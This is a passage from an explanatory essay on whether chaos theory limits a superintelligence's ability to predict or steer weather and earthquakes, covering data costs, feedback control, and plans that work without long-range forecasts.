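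None of this would do much for a weather simulation. The computation it needs already grows only in proportion to the number of cells and time steps, so a real shortcut has to leave cells out. The noise argument also differs from the hardness assumptions, which were guesses about what algorithms could do. It is based on the random motion of molecules, which physicists can measure and a better algorithm would not stop.

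### Data and the price of another week

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews the argument, made by earlier writers including Anderson, Lawrence and Martela, that an unpredictable environment limits what intelligence can achieve. In Martela's version, predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. Sotala gives weather as an example.

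A short calculation shows how steep the price is. If errors double every 1.5 days, then T more days of forecast require a starting error 2^(T/1.5) times smaller. Halving an error by averaging takes four times as many measurements, so their number has to grow by a factor of

2^(2T/1.5)

Extending a forecast by three days would take 16 times as many measurements, by a week about 650 times as many, and by two weeks about 420,000 times as many. ECMWF's model can currently draw on about 60 million observations a day. Multiplying that by 420,000 gives one observation a day for every 20 square metres of the Earth's surface. This would be far too expensive for a weather service, but a superintelligence with a large industry might manage it.

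Exponential growth in the data needed is not a firm limit by itself. The limit is firm for weather because the formula stops working once errors from thunderstorms dominate. Supporters of the data argument need this result from turbulence research to reach their conclusion.

Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't mean humans are anywhere near it. He also doubts that better forecasts always need many more variables. His evidence is a forecasting tournament on world events, in which the best amateurs, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

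That evidence doesn't apply easily to storms. Most people judge world events badly, so someone who thinks more carefully could do much better. Weather forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Sotala himself reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that includes them among the professions with genuine expertise. Better reasoning alone should therefore find fewer improvements in their field, though AI models have recently found some. Seismologists get feedback so rarely that they may have missed more, but a superintelligence would also have to wait for earthquakes to test its predictions.

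Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists "intrinsic complexity" among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with missing data, slow experiments, human obstacles and the laws of physics. In his view, even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. But he rejects both the idea that AI will transform everything at once and the idea that it will add little, and expects a "messy admixture" of the two that varies by field (quoted on the review site Brothers Judd). He also thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or intervening. Such tools work because they get around complexity and missing data. The equivalent for seismologists would be an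 instrument that could measure stress ten kilometres down, and a superintelligence might excel at inventing one.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different abilities as one. The table separates them, using the harbour manager's storm in three weeks.

| Claim about a superintelligence | What the manager would get | Which arguments bear on it |
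|---|---|---|
| It can predict exactly, far ahead | The day and hour of the gale | Noise, data and computation all count against it |
| It can give better probabilities | A 20 per cent chance of a gale that week, when the normal figure is 8 | Data and computation matter most, and shortcuts can help with both |
| It can control the storm | A gale that weakens or misses the harbour | Noise matters mainly between one push and the next, and power is a separate obstacle |
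| It can protect people from harm | No lives or boats lost | None of the three rules it out |

A more accurate probability can be useful even when the exact outcome can't be predicted. If securing a harbour against a storm costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, the work is worth doing when the chance of a storm is 20 per cent but not when it is 8 per cent. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable and that a superintelligence might be better at finding them. They add that the statistics can also change unpredictably, which makes even the probabilities hard to know. There is little evidence so far that forecasts can give useful odds for a single week more than two weeks ahead, and nobody knows how much those odds can improve.

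### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the chaos argument point out that none of its premises is specific to AI. The premises are that chaos is common, that plans need predictions, and that nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. If these showed that a superintelligence couldn't achieve much, they would show the same about humans, who have eradicated smallpox and travelled to the moon. To defend the argument, its supporters would have to show that people have already found most of the regularity in the world, leaving mostly chaos. The critics see no reason to believe that.

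This is a good objection to the leap from "chaos limits some predictions" to "a superintelligence would be little better than us", but not to a limit on one particular task. Humans can't predict a gale three weeks ahead either, so an argument that nobody can do it doesn't prove too much. AI Impacts rejects the broad conclusion. It thinks people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and doubts that humans with specialised AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence.

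Twin experiments have been used to estimate how much regularity in the weather is left to exploit, and they put the remaining gain for day-to-day forecasts at three to six days. That gain is large by the standards of the past century, but it would still leave forecasts short of three weeks. The estimates could be wrong, because every model simplifies clouds, but a critic who expects far more has to explain which part of the experiments is mistaken. The critics' point is stronger for earthquakes, where there is no comparable estimate. Faults may give usable signs that nobody has yet learned to detect, but it is equally possible that they don't.

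Some critics add that even a small advantage can matter a great deal, because an agent slightly better than its rivals may win almost every contest and its gains can build on one another. That is a reason to worry about a superintelligence competing with people, but the argument doesn't carry over to predicting storms, which don't compete with anyone. Extending a reliable forecast by one day gives people one more day to prepare, but it doesn't make the atmosphere any more predictable the following year.

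### Steering instead of predicting

The critics' strongest objection is to step 4, the premise that skill requires prediction. AI Impacts writes, "If you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. But it also describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that bring it back to them, so it rarely enters the part of the table where it bounces unpredictably. This lets them score very highly without having to predict 12 bounces.

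Feedback can control even the ball in the three-disk example. A machine could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it so that it hits the next disk within a tenth of a millimetre of a chosen spot. The error would grow to roughly half a millimetre by the disk after that, but the next nudge would remove it. The machine could keep the ball bouncing between the disks indefinitely because it has to predict only one bounce at a time, even though its aim is off by up to a million times the width of an atom.

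Some unstable systems don't even need measurements. A pendulum standing upside down falls over at the slightest touch, but it stays up if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. For a light rod of length l with a weight at the end, the condition is

(aω)² > 2gl

where a is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second and g is the strength of gravity. With a 20 cm rod and a movement of 1 cm, about 32 shakes a second are enough. The motor doesn't have to know which way the pendulum is leaning.

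Speed can also replace understanding. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a fast camera to detect the shape the person's hand is beginning to form, then makes the winning shape a few milliseconds later, so it doesn't need to predict the person's choice. In general, good prediction, fast reactions and strong pushes can partly substitute for one another.

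These examples refute step 4 as a general rule, but each involves a small object with a machine next to it. In the atmosphere, the large-scale pattern changes slowly enough for feedback to work. If its errors double every 1.5 days, they grow by 12 per cent in the six hours between corrections. Errors inside thunderstorms can grow more than sixtyfold in that time, which supports Hoffman's idea of changing the winds that steer a storm instead of the storm itself. Pushing strongly enough over a wide enough area is the hard part. In simulations, even well-chosen pushes have needed more power or equipment than anyone could now deliver at sea.

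Noise rules out the exact prediction a superintelligence would need to control the weather through small disturbances. Some critics hope chaos would make such control possible. They argue that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap at some other moment must be able to prevent one. They may be right that such a flap exists, but to choose it, the controller would have to know the rest of the atmosphere to the same precision, including every other butterfly.

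The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their interventions every day. The two sides still disagree about how much control is physically possible, and arguments about chaos can't settle that question.

### Plans that don't depend on the forecast

A sensible user would ask a superintelligence for a plan that works whatever happens, rather than a prediction of something unpredictable. In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied a related trade-off, between short-range and long-range forecasts, using a model of someone who adapts to a changing environment. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable, even when the distant future is very uncertain and changing course is expensive. A decision-maker who can adjust along the way doesn't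 have to commit to a guess about the distant future.

For example, if a harbour manager needs a day to move the boats, a reliable three-day forecast is enough to save them. A three-week forecast would help only with things that take longer, such as bringing in a crane or rescheduling a delivery. A superintelligence that found a way to clear the harbour in six hours would reduce the manager's need for long forecasts without learning anything new about the atmosphere.

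The case for such plans is even stronger for earthquakes, because no reliable short-range forecast exists. In a city where a large earthquake would kill 10,000 people in weak buildings, a new method that gave a day's warning of half of all large earthquakes would save an average of 4,500 lives per earthquake if nine in ten people got out each time. Strengthening the buildings enough to cut deaths by 80 per cent would save 8,000 without any warning. City planners would still need long-term probabilities to decide which buildings to strengthen first, but seismologists can already provide those.

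The same reasoning applies to hurricanes. Governments can change insurance rules and taxes decades ahead so that fewer people build on exposed coasts, knowing only that hurricanes will keep coming. Engineers and planners have long understood most of these measures. Cities put them off because they are expensive and unpopular, and because the disaster may not come while current officials are in office. A superintelligence could probably greatly reduce the expense, for instance by designing cheaper ways to reinforce old masonry, but people would still have to agree to pay for the work.
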